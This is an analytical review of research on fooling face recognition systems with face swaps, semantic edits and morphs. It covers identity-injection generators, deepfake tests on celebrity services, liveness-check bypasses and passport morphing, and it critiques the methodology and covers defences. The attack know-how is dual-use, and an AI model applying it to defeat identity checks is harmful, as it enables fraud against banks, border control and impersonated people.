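In an impersonation attack, PGD tries to raise the same similarity that appears in this formula. PGD changes the pixels of a single picture and has to start again for the next one, whereas training changes the generator's parameters over many thousands of pictures, after which the generator can produce a close match in one step. This training optimises the generator to pass a face recognition test, even if its makers only want a convincing likeness.

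A commercial service runs a different recogniser from *f*, so both face swaps and noise have to transfer to fool it. A swap has a better chance than noise because the generator usually lowers the penalty by drawing features that resemble B's, and any competent recogniser should respond to those.

### A generator that nobody trained to attack

In *Adversarial Identity Injection for Semantic Face Image Synthesis*, Tarollo, Fontanini and colleagues (2024) set out to build a better face editor. Their generator redraws a face from a map of where the hair, eyes, mouth and other regions lie, a "style code" for the look of each region, and an embedding from a face recogniser. During training, all three inputs came from the same photograph, and an identity loss rewarded the generator for reproducing that person's embedding.

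The researchers then took the map and style codes from A and the embedding from B. The generator had learned to match whatever embedding it received, so it drew a face that looked much like A, but recognisers often accepted it as B. The table gives success rates at an FMR of 1% for the face swap and for two of the 11 purpose-built attacks it was compared with. Adv-Attribute, which hides the target's identity in features such as glasses, was the best of the 11 on every network.

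| Method | IR152 | MobileFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 26.0% | 29.9% | 3.5% |
| Adv-Attribute | 44.3% | 50.2% | 31.8% |
| Identity injection, trained with FaceNet | 48.3% | 40.6% | 77.6% |
| Identity injection, trained with ArcFace | 67.8% | 98.1% | 72.2% |

The 77.6% is that high partly because the attacked FaceNet has the same architecture as the one used in training, though with different parameters. But the version trained with ArcFace did almost as well on FaceNet, and more than twice as well as Adv-Attribute.

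The comparison has some problems. Tarollo and colleagues copied the rival attacks' figures from the Adv-Attribute paper, although they say they used the same settings. Their published formula for success also compares the new picture with A instead of B. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes a match with the target, but read literally it would count failures as successes. More importantly, most rival attacks start from a real photograph of A, while this method redraws the whole face. Even with A's own embedding, the redrawn face had an average similarity to the original of only 0.62 to 0.90, depending on the networks, so redrawing lost some of A's identity before the generator added any of B's.

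Tarollo and colleagues distinguish their method from face swapping, which is supposed to make a viewer see B. They claim that a viewer could hardly notice the change their method makes. To support this, they compare two redrawn faces, one with A's embedding and one with B's. The two are nearly identical at most pixels, with small differences around the eyes, eyebrows and nose. They report no test with viewers, and someone who compared the result with the original photograph might notice more. Still, the recognisers' outputs changed far more than the pictures did, so an identity loss can probably make a recogniser match a face to B without making it look obviously like B.

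### Three services and five sets of fakes

In *Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?*, Tariq, Jeon and Woo (2021) tested the celebrity recognition services of Amazon, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver. They sent about 16,200 fake pictures, at roughly a dollar per thousand requests. They first cropped each face with MTCNN so that the services received only one face per picture, whereas a pasted picture might contain two.

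The fakes came from five datasets. CelebDF is a public collection of face swaps, and FCelebDF contains swaps from online videos of 50 female celebrities. VoxCelebTH and CelebFOM use reenactment, which animates a photograph of one person with another person's movements. CelebBlend consists of morphs made with FaceApp, a phone app.

A targeted attack succeeded if the service named B, and an untargeted attack succeeded if it named any celebrity. Each cell below gives the targeted success rate, then the untargeted one.

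| Dataset | Kind of fake | Pictures | Amazon | Microsoft | Naver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebDF | Face swap | 5,638 | 10.7% / 42.5% | 21.3% / 24.4% | 2.1% / 99.8% |
| FCelebDF | Face swap | 5,000 | 11.3% / 34.4% | 5.9% / 7.2% | 5.2% / 98.6% |
| VoxCelebTH | Reenactment | 3,200 | 68.7% / 77.8% | 78.0% / 78.8% | 0.0% / 99.9% |
| CelebFOM | Reenactment | 2,176 | 47.5% / 65.0% | 58.3% / 60.3% | 2.6% / 99.8% |
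| CelebBlend | Morph | 180 | 13.9% / 42.2% | 19.0% / 21.2% | 13.3% / 99.9% |

The paper's headline figures, 78.0% for targeted attacks and 99.9% for untargeted ones, are not results for face swaps. The 78.0% comes from reenactment. A reenacted picture starts as a photograph of B and contains nobody else's face, so a service that names B has identified the right person. Naming B is an error only if the service is also supposed to reject synthetic pictures.

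The targeted rate for the two face swap datasets combined was about 11% on Amazon, 14% on Microsoft and 4% on Naver. Tariq and colleagues attribute the low rates to the difficulty of making good swaps. The design of the software probably mattered too. They cite the open-source program faceswap as a typical tool, and programs of that generation generally didn't use an identity loss. These programs trained one encoder on photographs of both people, A and B, and a separate decoder for each, then ran A's picture through B's decoder. The training didn't involve a recogniser, so it didn't directly reward a match with B's embedding.

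### What an untargeted success means

Naver's service always returned a name, even when its confidence was as low as 0.01%. Amazon's returned no name below about 55%, and Microsoft's none below about 70%. Naver would presumably also name an unknown person, so the 99.9% figure reflects its reporting rule and is almost no evidence about deepfakes. Naver also recognised few Western celebrities. On CelebDF, its average confidence was 33.7% for real photographs and 31.7% for fakes.

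The untargeted rates for Amazon and Microsoft are harder to interpret because they combine three outcomes. When Tariq and colleagues put Kate Winslet's face into a video of Nicole Kidman, Amazon returned "Kate Winslet" with 95% confidence, which is a successful impersonation. With Cate Blanchett's face in the same video, it returned "Naomi Watts", a third person, with 99% confidence. A swap of Denzel Washington's face into a video of Jamie Foxx was identified as "Jamie Foxx" with 97% confidence. The swap did not change the name, yet the paper's definition counts it as a success.

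The untargeted rate doesn't measure evasion either, because it counts a picture that gets no name as a failure, even though the service didn't recognize A. On CelebDF, Microsoft returned no name for 75.6% of the swaps and B's name for another 21.3%, so it failed to name A at least 96.9% of the time. For Amazon, the same sum gives at least 68.2%. The services may also have missed A in some of the unaltered frames, and the paper doesn't report how often, so these figures don't show how many of the misses the swaps caused. Even so, the swaps were probably much better at hiding A than at passing for B.

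The Jamie Foxx result was part of a pattern. Most CelebDF swaps between Black celebrities were identified as the person in the original video. Tariq and colleagues suggest that the recognisers are biased, that the swapping software works less well on Black faces, or both. Amazon's similarity scores are evidence that the recogniser is at least part of the cause. Swaps meant to show Foxx, Washington, Will Smith or Don Cheadle averaged 89% to 95% similarity to the intended person, compared with 81.4% over all 58 celebrities. If those swaps had failed, the scores would mean that Amazon's software rated different Black men as close matches.

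### Confidence, similarity and repeated attempts

Tariq and colleagues also used four finer measures:

- "High confidence" is the share of named fakes for which the service was more than 90% sure. It ranged from 42% to 86.5% for Microsoft and from 27.3% to 73.4% for Amazon, but never exceeded 4.3% for Naver. A simple cut-off at 90% would therefore have removed nearly all of Naver's wrong names, though probably many of its right ones too.
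- "High fidelity" is the share of fakes that the service named with more confidence than it had in a real photograph of B. Amazon reached 28.2% on VoxCelebTH. The name doesn't have to be B's, so this isn't really a measure of how lifelike the fakes were.
- "High similarity" covers fakes that got no name but scored above 80% against a real photograph of B in the service's separate face comparison tool. For Amazon, this was between 30% and 94.4% of the unnamed fakes, depending on the dataset.
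- "Successful impersonation" is the share of celebrities for whom at least one fake got the right name. The paper gives Microsoft 58 out of 58 on CelebDF, although its detailed results show no recognised fake of Don Cheadle.

The similarity results suggest that a swap can fail at identification and still pass verification. Amazon's default threshold for face comparison was 80%, and the average CelebDF swap scored slightly above it. Microsoft's tool gave the same swaps an average of 50.9%. A customer verifying identities with Amazon's tool at the default threshold would have been at much greater risk than the targeted rate of 10.7% implies.

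The count of celebrities better reflects the position of an attacker who can make many swaps and use the best one. CelebDF has about 97 fakes per celebrity. If each swap had an independent 21.3% chance of fooling Microsoft's service, ten attempts would give a 91% chance that at least one succeeds. The real figure would be lower, because swaps of the same two people tend to succeed or fail together.

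### A filter in front of the service

Tariq and colleagues propose a defence that runs every picture through a deepfake detector before sending it to the recognition service. Their best version used another trained model to combine three detectors, and was 98.2% accurate across all the datasets. They report that it reduced the targeted rate from 28.0% to 0.50% on Amazon and from 33.1% to 0.60% on Microsoft, and the untargeted rate on Naver from 99.6% to 1.79%.

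Each of these reduced rates equals the original rate multiplied by the detector's overall error rate of 1.8%, so they appear to be calculated rather than measured. The calculation is questionable because the overall error rate includes real pictures that the detector rejects. A stricter version accepted a picture only if all three detectors judged it real, so it should have let through no more fakes than any one of them alone. But the paper reports an attack success rate of 14.1% against it on Naver, compared with 2.49% against a single detector. The stricter version was less accurate because it rejected more real pictures, and the calculation counted those rejections as successful attacks.

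The researchers also trained the detectors on fakes from the same five datasets. They acknowledge that existing detectors may not work on new kinds of deepfake, so the filter could perform much worse against an unfamiliar face-swapping program.

### What has changed since 2021

All these rates describe the services and face-swapping programs of about 2020. Amazon's documentation still describes a celebrity feature. When Tariq and colleagues did their tests, Google already restricted its celebrity service to media and entertainment companies and approved partners, and it turned down the researchers' request to use it. A provider can also raise the confidence it requires before returning a name, which would change both success rates even with the same recogniser.

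Face swaps have since improved. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reports that DreamID, a 2025 model, reproduces the target's identity better than earlier models under difficult conditions, and that FastSwap can produce high-resolution swaps in real time. A better match with the target's identity should raise the targeted rate, but estimating how much would require a new test on the current services.

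### Fooling the matcher or the live check

A celebrity service only has to match a face in a still picture, but a bank that opens accounts online also has to check that the applicant is in front of a camera. The bank typically uses a matcher to compare the applicant's face with an identity document, and separately checks that a live person is present, for example by asking the applicant to turn their head. A face swap can pass the matcher and still fail the live check. The bank also has to make sure that the video comes from a real camera, because an attacker may feed in synthetic video.

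The World Economic Forum study reviewed 17 face-swapping tools discussed on darknet forums, Telegram and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Five offered genuine real-time swapping, and three of those could also pass the result to another program as if it came from a camera. Only six used methods that preserve subtle facial movement, and only two had special handling for poor lighting. These counts are based on claims in the tools' websites and documentation, since the researchers didn't test the tools. The study also covers eight tools for replacing a camera's video. Most had trouble staying in sync with random prompts, and they generally failed against verification apps with built-in integrity checks.

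Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, demonstrated both kinds of failure at the RSA Conference in San Francisco in March 2026. The closest thing to a first-hand account is on ESET's site, WeLiveSecurity. Moore added himself to a face recognition watchlist at a busy London station, then walked through the monitored area while software put Tom Cruise's face over his in the camera feed. The system didn't flag him. He may have done this well before the conference, because the National Cyber Security Show's *Facing reality* (2025) advertised a watchlist demonstration for April 2025.

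The station test was more controlled than it sounds. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* identifies the station as Waterloo and the software as Corsight, a commercial recogniser. *Czy można ukraść rysy twarzy?* (2026), from the Polish business site eGospodarka.pl, reports that the operators had agreed to the test and that the system reliably identified Moore when he didn't use a swap. The swapping software altered the video before it reached the recogniser. A wanted person in a station would need similar access to the camera system, and could also use that access to cut the feed.

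Moore evaded the watchlist and may also have impersonated Cruise. Biometric Update reports that he appeared to the recognition system as the actor, while WeLiveSecurity reports only that the system never recognised or flagged him. Moore's face wasn't in the video the recogniser received, so it was arguably correct not to flag him, and the failure was in treating the feed as genuine.

For his bank test, Moore instead used an altered identity document and an AI-generated face to open a real account in the name of someone who doesn't exist, and an injected video passed the liveness check. If the document and the video showed the same invented face, the matcher correctly matched them. The errors were accepting the document and treating the video as a live person. Moore closed the account and told the bank, which has since blocked the method, according to WeLiveSecurity.

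According to Biometric Update, Moore thinks basic prompts such as blinking and head turns no longer give meaningful protection. The World Economic Forum study gives a more favorable assessment of live checks, at least when the prompts are random and the system measures the timing of the response. Moore's success at one bank shows that such an attack is possible, but neither source measured how often live checks fail.

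SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that Spanish police arrested a man for 38 alleged attempts to impersonate 30 people in live video checks to obtain digital certificates. He allegedly combined face-changing software with forged documents. The software failed briefly during one check, revealing his real face.

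## Can changes of make-up, hair or age do the same?

An attacker can keep A's face rather than swap it, and have an image generator change the hair, make-up, age or expression. These edits alone almost never make a recogniser identify A as a particular other person. Several attacks built around such edits often succeed, but they also adjust thousands of values inside the generator, and most of their success seems to come from those adjustments.

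### Searching a generator's settings

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, gave this kind of attack a general form. A generator *G* takes the source image *x* and a short list of settings *a*, one for each attribute, such as glasses or age. The attacker looks for settings that make a classifier *f* mislabel the result, by minimising

$$L(a) = \max\big(0,\; f_i(G(x,a)) - \max_{j \neq i} f_j(G(x,a))\big)$$

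Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the score for the correct label and *f<sub>j</sub>* is the score for any other label. The loss reaches zero when another label's score matches the correct label's. The published formula has the two scores swapped, which would make the loss zero while the classifier was still right. Backpropagation runs through the classifier and then the generator, so it gives a slope for each setting instead of each pixel.

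The tests used a classifier that labelled faces as male or female, an answer that is much easier to change than a person's identity. It was 99.7% accurate on ordinary photographs. On 500 of them, optimising age alone lowered its accuracy to 35%, and optimising three attributes together lowered it to between 1% and 3%. With a different generator and five attributes, however, optimisation left the accuracy at 70.4%, while picking the best of ten random settings lowered it to 32.8%.

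In the same comparison, PGD noise left the accuracy at 26.2%. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which looks for a small change just big enough to fool the network, lowered it to zero. Joshi and colleagues set the noise budget at 1.74, the largest pixel change in their multi-attribute edits. If pixel values ran from −1 to 1, as they often do in image generators, PGD could change each value by up to 222 of 255 levels, enough to repaint almost the whole picture. Its failure on a quarter of the pictures is probably due to poor tuning.

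They also prove a bound for a much simpler case: a linear classifier, two bell-shaped clouds of data with spread *σ*, and an attacker who can move a picture only along *k* fixed directions, by at most ε per value. The share *β* of inputs that the attacker can get misclassified satisfies

$$\beta \le \exp\left(-\frac{(m - k c\,\varepsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \quad \text{if } m \ge k c\,\varepsilon$$

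where *m* measures how well the classifier has learned to separate the clouds, and *c* how strongly the directions affect its score. Suppose *m* is 3, *σ* is 1 and *c*ε is 0.5. With one direction, at most 4.4% of inputs are vulnerable, and with four directions the limit rises to 61%. The paper's abstract presents the bound as showing that such adversarial examples exist, but an upper limit on the attacker's success can't show that. It does support the more modest idea that an attacker with few settings has little room to work in.

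### From one setting to 200,000

In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) attacked face recognisers by adjusting either a single setting or a great many. They used StarGAN, a network that redraws a face with a chosen attribute changed. Its encoder turns the picture into a feature map, a grid of numbers that describe each part of the face, and its decoder draws a picture from the map.

The simple attack has one number to choose, which sets how far to apply an edit such as blond hair. The stronger attack takes the feature map *h* for the original face and the map *h*<sub>edit</sub> for the edited one, and blends them value by value:

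$$h^* = \beta \odot h + (1 - \beta) \odot h_{\text{edit}}$$

Each entry of *β* can take its own value between 0 and 1. The optimiser adjusts the entries to bring the decoded picture's embedding close to the target's, with a penalty when neighbouring entries differ sharply. In StarGAN's standard design, a 112 × 112 picture has a feature map of 28 × 28 × 256, or about 200,000 values. The picture itself has 37,632 values, so this attack has over five times as many numbers to adjust as pixel noise does.

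The researchers tested 1,280 pairs of people and 17 attributes, mostly to do with hair colour and expression. These are the white-box impersonation rates on four networks at an FMR of 0.1%:

| What the attacker adjusts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the plain edit, best of 17 | 0.08% to 0.31% |
| One number, the strength of the edit | 0.08% to 0.31% |
| The blend of feature maps, best of 17 | 100% |
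| Pixel values (CW) | 100% |

A rate of 0.31% is four pairs out of 1,280. At this FMR, a recogniser would wrongly accept about one of 1,280 unaltered pairs, and the plain edits had 17 chances to succeed on each pair. Changing someone's hair colour or expression therefore did little or no better than leaving the image unaltered.

The stronger attack's success did depend on the attribute. At an FMR of 0.01%, pale skin and glasses worked better than an open mouth or arched eyebrows, which succeeded less than half the time. Qiu and colleagues take this to mean that the networks are more robust to local changes of shape than to changes of colour. But opening the mouth probably leaves most of the feature map unchanged, and *β* has no effect where the two maps agree. Pale skin changes the whole face, so the optimiser can alter more of the feature map.

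### Adding noise to the edit

Later attacks combine several attributes or choose among them. Jia, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Adv-Attribute*, use StyleGAN, which draws a face from a list of numbers called a latent code. Moving the code in a known direction adds a smile or a pair of glasses. Their attack changes A's code *m* to

$$m' = m + \sum_i (z_i + n_i)$$

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is the plain edit for one of five attributes (smile, glasses, moustache, pale skin and blur) and *n<sub>i</sub>* is noise from a small trained network. At each step, the method updates the noise for whichever attribute most increases the similarity to the target. It balances this against a penalty for large changes and for straying from the plain edit.

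In the paper's ablations, removing either the choice of attribute or the balancing lowers the success rate by at most 3.8 percentage points. The ablations don't include a more informative test, setting every *n<sub>i</sub>* to zero, which would leave only the plain edits.

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* introduces an attack called SAA-StarGAN. The attack edits each attribute in turn, measures how far A's embedding moves, and picks the attribute that moves it most. It then optimises a blend of feature maps, much as SemanticAdv does. The generator can edit 40 attributes, including gender, and choosing the one that moves the embedding most may favour edits that make A look like someone else. SemanticAdv, by contrast, uses 17 attributes that its developers thought would preserve identity.

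### Do edits transfer better than noise?

All three papers claim that their edits transfer to unseen networks better than noise does. The table shows impersonation rates from each paper, alongside those of the best noise attack in the same test. The fifth row uses ArcFace as the substitute model, and the last uses FaceNet.

| Attack under test | Attacked system | FMR | Success | SemanticAdv in the same test | Best noise attack |
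|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Face++ (commercial) | 0.1% | 67.7% | – | 56.1% |
| SemanticAdv | AliYun (commercial) | 0.1% | 36.5% | – | 30.0% |
| Adv-Attribute | MobileFace | 1% | 50.2% | 19.4% | 29.9% |
| Adv-Attribute | FaceNet | 1% | 31.8% | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| SAA-StarGAN | 50-layer CosFace | 0.1% | 80.5% | 45.0% | 69.7% |
| SAA-StarGAN | ArcFace | 0.1% | 46.8% | 32.4% | 13.4% |

The newest attack does best in every comparison, but SemanticAdv does worse when other people test it. In its developers' tests, SemanticAdv beat the best noise attack on both commercial services. In the SAA-StarGAN tests, the noise attack MIM beat it on eight of the nine unseen networks with either substitute, although both papers used a noise budget of 8/255. SAA-StarGAN's headline lead of 35.5 percentage points is over SemanticAdv, and its lead over MIM on the same network is 10.8 points.

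Make-up has had mixed results. Jia and colleagues also tested Adv-Makeup, which adds eye shadow. On one set of celebrity photographs, it succeeded 10.5% of the time against FaceNet, three times as often as PGD, but 10.8% of the time against IR152, less than half as often as PGD.

Each test used the same threshold for every attack, so thresholds don't explain these rankings. Unequal budgets are a bigger problem for the comparison. In the SemanticAdv and SAA-StarGAN tests, MIM could change each pixel value by at most eight levels, while the edits had no such limit. Jia and colleagues tried to match noise and edits by setting the noise budget to the average pixel change that their own attack made, which they put at 0.3. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 76 levels. Yet if they measured mean squared errors on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the errors they report imply a typical change of about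 nine levels for PGD and eight for their own attack. In that case, the changes were similar in size, but PGD used only a small part of its budget and might have transferred better if it had used more.

The attacks are not well matched in image quality either. In a study with 77 people, Qiu and colleagues showed an original and an altered picture for two seconds and asked which looked more reasonable. Participants chose the SemanticAdv picture 39% of the time and the CW picture 30%, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the altered picture from the original. SemanticAdv looked somewhat better than CW, but the study left out the stronger noise attacks. Jia and colleagues rely on FID, a score that compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures. Their attack scored 68.5, against 94.4 for PGD (lower is better). A generator trained to draw realistic faces has an advantage on that score,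 even if a viewer would notice an added moustache.

How strict a threshold the attacker aims for may matter more than the kind of attack. Qiu and colleagues made pictures using one network and tested them on another at an FMR of 0.1%. When they stopped once the first network accepted the picture at that same FMR, 23.6% of the SemanticAdv pictures and 8.0% of the CW pictures transferred to the second. When they continued until the first network accepted the picture at an FMR of 0.01%, the rates rose to 88.8% and 61.7%. SemanticAdv transferred more often in both cases, but CW with the stricter threshold did far better than SemanticAdv with the looser one.

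### Is it the edit or the fine detail?

One of the baselines in the SemanticAdv paper helps to separate the two. It makes the plain StarGAN edit first and then adds CW noise to the edited picture. At an FMR of 0.1%, the results on the commercial services were:

| Attack | Face++ | AliYun |
|---|---|---|
| CW noise alone | 37.2% | 18.0% |
| Plain edit, then CW noise | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| SemanticAdv | 67.7% | 36.5% |

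The visible edit accounts for about 10 points of the 30-percentage-point gap between CW and SemanticAdv on Face++, and for 2 of the 18.5 points on AliYun. The rest comes from letting the optimiser work through the generator instead of directly on the pixels. The generator still constrains the optimiser, so the changes in SemanticAdv pictures are concentrated around the edited feature, while CW noise covers the whole picture evenly.

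When SAA-StarGAN changes two attributes instead of one, the visible difference is bigger, but the success rate on the 50-layer CosFace falls from 80.5% to 73.0%. This also hints that the visible edit is not the main reason the attack succeeds, because a second edit should have helped if it were.

Another result in that paper seems to conflict with this. Its "Random Selection" baseline makes two random edits and mixes the resulting pictures using a single number. It reportedly succeeds at white-box impersonation on FaceNet 99.7% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.31% or less that Qiu and colleagues got from one number. The baseline may have included some optimisation that the paper doesn't describe.

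*StyleAdv* (Le and Carlsson, 2024) offers the most direct test, though mainly for evasion. It presents a tool for protecting people's photographs from recognition. One version edits A's latent code, guided by an attribute such as a beard or purple hair. The other takes the fine detail that StyleGAN fails to reproduce when it redraws A, alters that detail to mislead the recogniser, and feeds it back into the generator. This second version makes no nameable edit. Across five networks and two collections of photographs, the fine-detail version evaded verification 94.9% to 100% of the time, and the latent-code version 93.2% to 99.8%. Altering fine detail was therefore enough for evasion, without any change of hair or age.

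Redrawing alone may account for part of these rates, because it can lose some of the person's identity, as Tarollo and colleagues found, and the comparison has no control in which the generator only redraws A. The tool may also check its progress on the attacked network one to three times to decide when to stop, so this isn't always a pure transfer attack. Impersonation worked much less often than evasion.

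The choice of edit still had some effect. Guiding the attack with a beard or baldness moved the embedding furthest from A. Among edits made with the same program, a change of expression moved it least. Le and Carlsson suggest that edits that hide A well tend to imitate B poorly.

The paper's comparison with noise is weak. Its only noise attack is Fawkes, a privacy tool that adds faint noise to photographs, and it doesn't test PGD. The latent edits moved the embedding further than Fawkes did on four of five networks, but further than SemanticAdv on only two. The paper reports a mean squared error of 0.4456 for Fawkes, which implies a typical change of at least 85 levels per value, even on a scale from −1 to 1. That is far too much for faint noise, so the image-quality scores are hard to trust.

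*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) generates a new face instead of editing a photograph. The attacker can choose the face's attributes, such as a different gender from the target's, and the recogniser still accepts it as the target. The paper reports a success rate of over 93% on Amazon's face comparison tool at the default threshold, after a single batch of 100 pictures. Tariq and colleagues' face swaps showed that this threshold is fairly lenient.

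## When a picture combines two people, what is the right answer?

An attack success rate counts how often a system gives the answer the attacker wanted, but it doesn't establish that the answer was wrong. For a norm-bounded perturbation, a short argument fills that gap:

1. The source image shows A.
2. The change is too small to affect whom a viewer sees.
3. The altered picture therefore still shows A.
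4. The system names B, so it has made an error.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, put this formally. Their "labelling oracle" *O* stands for human judgement. It gives each picture its true label, or the symbol ⊥ if no label fits. Call the system's answer *g*. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any picture *x′* made so that *g*(*x′*) ≠ *O*(*x′*). Asking people about every picture is slow, so researchers usually check two easier conditions:

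$$g(x') \neq g(x), \qquad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

These conditions identify an error only if *O*(*x′*) = *O*(*x*), which step 2 assumes. That assumption is very likely true for a face altered by eight levels per value.

A visible edit can leave the argument intact, since A in sunglasses is still A, but the argument fails when the edit adds someone else's features. If the attacker pastes in B's face, the picture may show two people, so step 3 no longer gives a single answer. A full swap makes step 2 false because it replaces most of what viewers would recognise A by. With a morph, even step 1 fails, because a morph starts from two photographs and there is no more reason to call one the source image than the other.

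### Four standards of correctness

A tester could judge the system's answer by any of four standards:

- Provenance: whose photograph did the attacker alter?
- Viewers: whom do people recognise in the result?
- Camera: who was physically in front of the lens?
- Rejection: should the system have refused to name anyone?

The table applies the standards to four pictures. For the camera standard, suppose the first three pictures come from a live feed of A and the blend is a passport photograph that someone presents at a border gate.

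| Picture | Provenance | Viewers | Camera | Reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch of B's face at the edge | A | A, and perhaps B as well | A | If the rules require a single face |
| B's eyes and nose in A's head | A | A, B or a stranger | A | Yes, in an identity check |
| Complete swap | A | Usually B | A | Yes, in an identity check |
| Equal blend | Both | A, B or a stranger | Whoever presents it | Yes, as a document photograph |

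When the patch is at the edge, "B" is the wrong answer by provenance and by the camera standard, even if it is the right name for the crop the network received. Software that lists everyone in a photograph should arguably return both names.

Provenance works as a standard for noise attacks, but it has a serious flaw for composites because the right answer depends on the picture's history. An attacker could put B's eyes and nose into A's photograph, or put A's head around the eyes and nose in B's photograph, and end up with the same file. The right answer would be A in the first case and B in the second, but no recogniser could distinguish the two cases.

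The camera standard has a similar limit. By this standard, the right answer in Jake Moore's station test was Moore, but the recogniser never received his face. The standard is therefore a fair test of the whole security system, including the camera and its connection, but not of the recogniser alone.

Rejecting the picture avoids choosing a name, and is usually the safest answer for an identity check. However, a system that rejects suspicious pictures will also reject some genuine ones. NIST points out that someone has to spend time resolving each false alarm, and that even a morph detector that misses many morphs would be useful if it never raised false alarms. An archive that wants to find every clip in which B seems to be on screen has less reason to reject a face swap, and would probably want the name that viewers would give.

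### What viewers see in a combined face

Applying the viewer standard requires evidence about whom viewers see, and they don't always see A or B. Young, Hellawell and Hay (1987), in *Configurational Information in Face Perception*, joined the top half of one familiar face to the bottom half of another. When the halves lined up, they seemed to fuse into an unfamiliar face, and people had trouble identifying the parts. The effect disappeared when the picture was upside down. Young and colleagues found the same difficulty with halves of unfamiliar faces.

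Psychologists still disagree about what this effect measures. *A composite face effect for vertically divided faces* (2025) describes two versions of the test. Researchers take the original to show that people perceive the halves as one face, and the later one to show that people can't attend to only one half. On either account, lining up B's features with A's may produce a face that viewers would call neither A nor B. B's features would be easier to identify in the corner of the picture. So when an attacker moves a pasted face, the right answer by the viewer standard may change along with the system's answer.

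A 1996 demonstration by Sinha and Poggio closely matches the second case in the table. In a photograph of Bill Clinton and Al Gore, they replaced the inner features of Gore's face with Clinton's. People still tend to see Clinton and Gore, because the hair and head shape are Gore's. The setting also helps, since viewers expect the man standing with President Clinton to be his vice-president. This was one picture rather than a measured experiment, but it shows that viewers can name A when the eyes, nose and mouth are B's. A recogniser might well name B, because alignment cuts away much of the hair and the outline of the head. By the viewer standard, that answer would be right for the crop but wrong for the full picture.

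Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017), in *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, asked 28 people to act as passport officers. Each saw 49 pairs of pictures, a traveller's face beside a passport photograph, and decided whether the two matched. The passport photograph showed the traveller, a different person, or a morph of the two in one of five proportions. Nobody mentioned morphs to them. The participants accepted 91% of the genuine photographs, 8% of those showing a different person, and 68% of the equal blends of the two faces.

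In a second experiment, 42 people saw examples of morphs first and could answer "match", "mismatch" or "morph". They accepted only 21% of the equal blends as a match, still well above the 8% they accepted when the photo showed a different person. Individual participants spotted between 14% and 100% of the equal blends, and some who were excellent at matching ordinary faces were very poor at spotting blends. In a third experiment, a Samsung phone accepted equal blends about 27% of the time.

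Earlier research had found that people viewing a series of morphs between two familiar faces see a sharp boundary where one person becomes the other. For unfamiliar faces, Robertson and colleagues found that acceptance declined gradually. Participants accepted blends with 70% of the traveller about as often as genuine photographs, and acceptance fell with each step down to 50%, 30% and 10%. The answer under the viewer standard therefore depends on whether the viewer knows the faces. Fans may have a fairly definite answer for a blend of two celebrities, but a border guard who knows neither person has to judge how much resemblance is enough.

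Better morphs may remove most of the benefit of a warning. The second experiment's instructions told people to look for flaws such as the ghostly outline of another face. *Face morphing attacks* (2019) used more realistic morphs and found that people were poor at spotting them and that training didn't help significantly. It also points out that Robertson and colleagues compared each morph with only one of the two people in it. If the other person would also have been accepted 68% of the time, both could have passed in anywhere from 36% to 68% of attempts.

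### One passport for two people

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) uses a story to show how a criminal could exploit a morph that passes for both people. A criminal wants to fly but would be arrested if he used his own passport. A friend with no criminal record agrees to help and applies for a passport with a morph of their two faces. The picture looks like the friend, so the officer issues the passport, and the criminal travels on it.

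The attack works because many countries let applicants bring their own printed photograph. Ferrara and Franco (2022), in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, think the most effective remedy is to take the photograph at the passport office, but they doubt that every country will adopt it. Passports already issued would still be a risk. Ferrara and Franco also report that government agencies have found a few real attempts, and that the number of successful ones is hard to estimate because nobody notices them.

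The passport is genuine, so it passes checks on its printing and chip. If the criminal presents it, "match" is the wrong answer by the camera standard, because the document belongs to his friend. If the friend presents it, "match" is correct, although the photograph should never have been in the passport. In both cases, the gate's software compares two similar faces. The original mistake was accepting the morph as a reference picture, which breaks the unique link between a sample and its subject described in *Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks* (Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2019).

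Their example shows how completely that link can fail. A commercial recogniser with a match threshold of 0.5 scored photographs of two people at 0.03 against each other. It scored a morph of the two between 0.75 and 0.94 against photographs of each person.

The geometry of embeddings helps explain this. If the embeddings of A and B have a cosine similarity *s*, the direction halfway between them has a similarity of √((1 + *s*)/2) to each. A system with a lenient threshold can therefore accept one picture as both people, as in the earlier example of embeddings at right angles. Morphing is one way to make such a picture. Greater accuracy may not help, since Singh and Ramachandra, whose attack appears below, cite NIST tests in which the more accurate systems were more vulnerable to morphs.

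### Measuring a shared match

The usual measure for impostors is the share of attempts in which the system accepts someone who isn't the enrolled person. Gomez-Barrero (2018), in *Vulnerability Eval. for Presentation + Morphing Attacks*, explains why it doesn't suit morphs: a morph succeeds only if the system matches it to everyone who contributed to it. *Biometric Systems under Morphing Attacks* (2017) therefore proposed the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR). For *M* morphs, with *S<sub>m,n</sub>* as the similarity between morph *m* and a new photograph of contributor *n*, and *t* as the threshold, it is

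$$\mathrm{MMPMR}(t) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\Big[\min_{n} S_{m,n} > t\Big]$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the lower of the two scores passes the threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose four morphs score (0.8, 0.7), (0.9, 0.4), (0.6, 0.55) and (0.95, 0.2) against their two contributors, with a threshold of 0.5. Six of the eight comparisons (75%) pass, but only two of the four morphs match both people, so the MMPMR is 50%.

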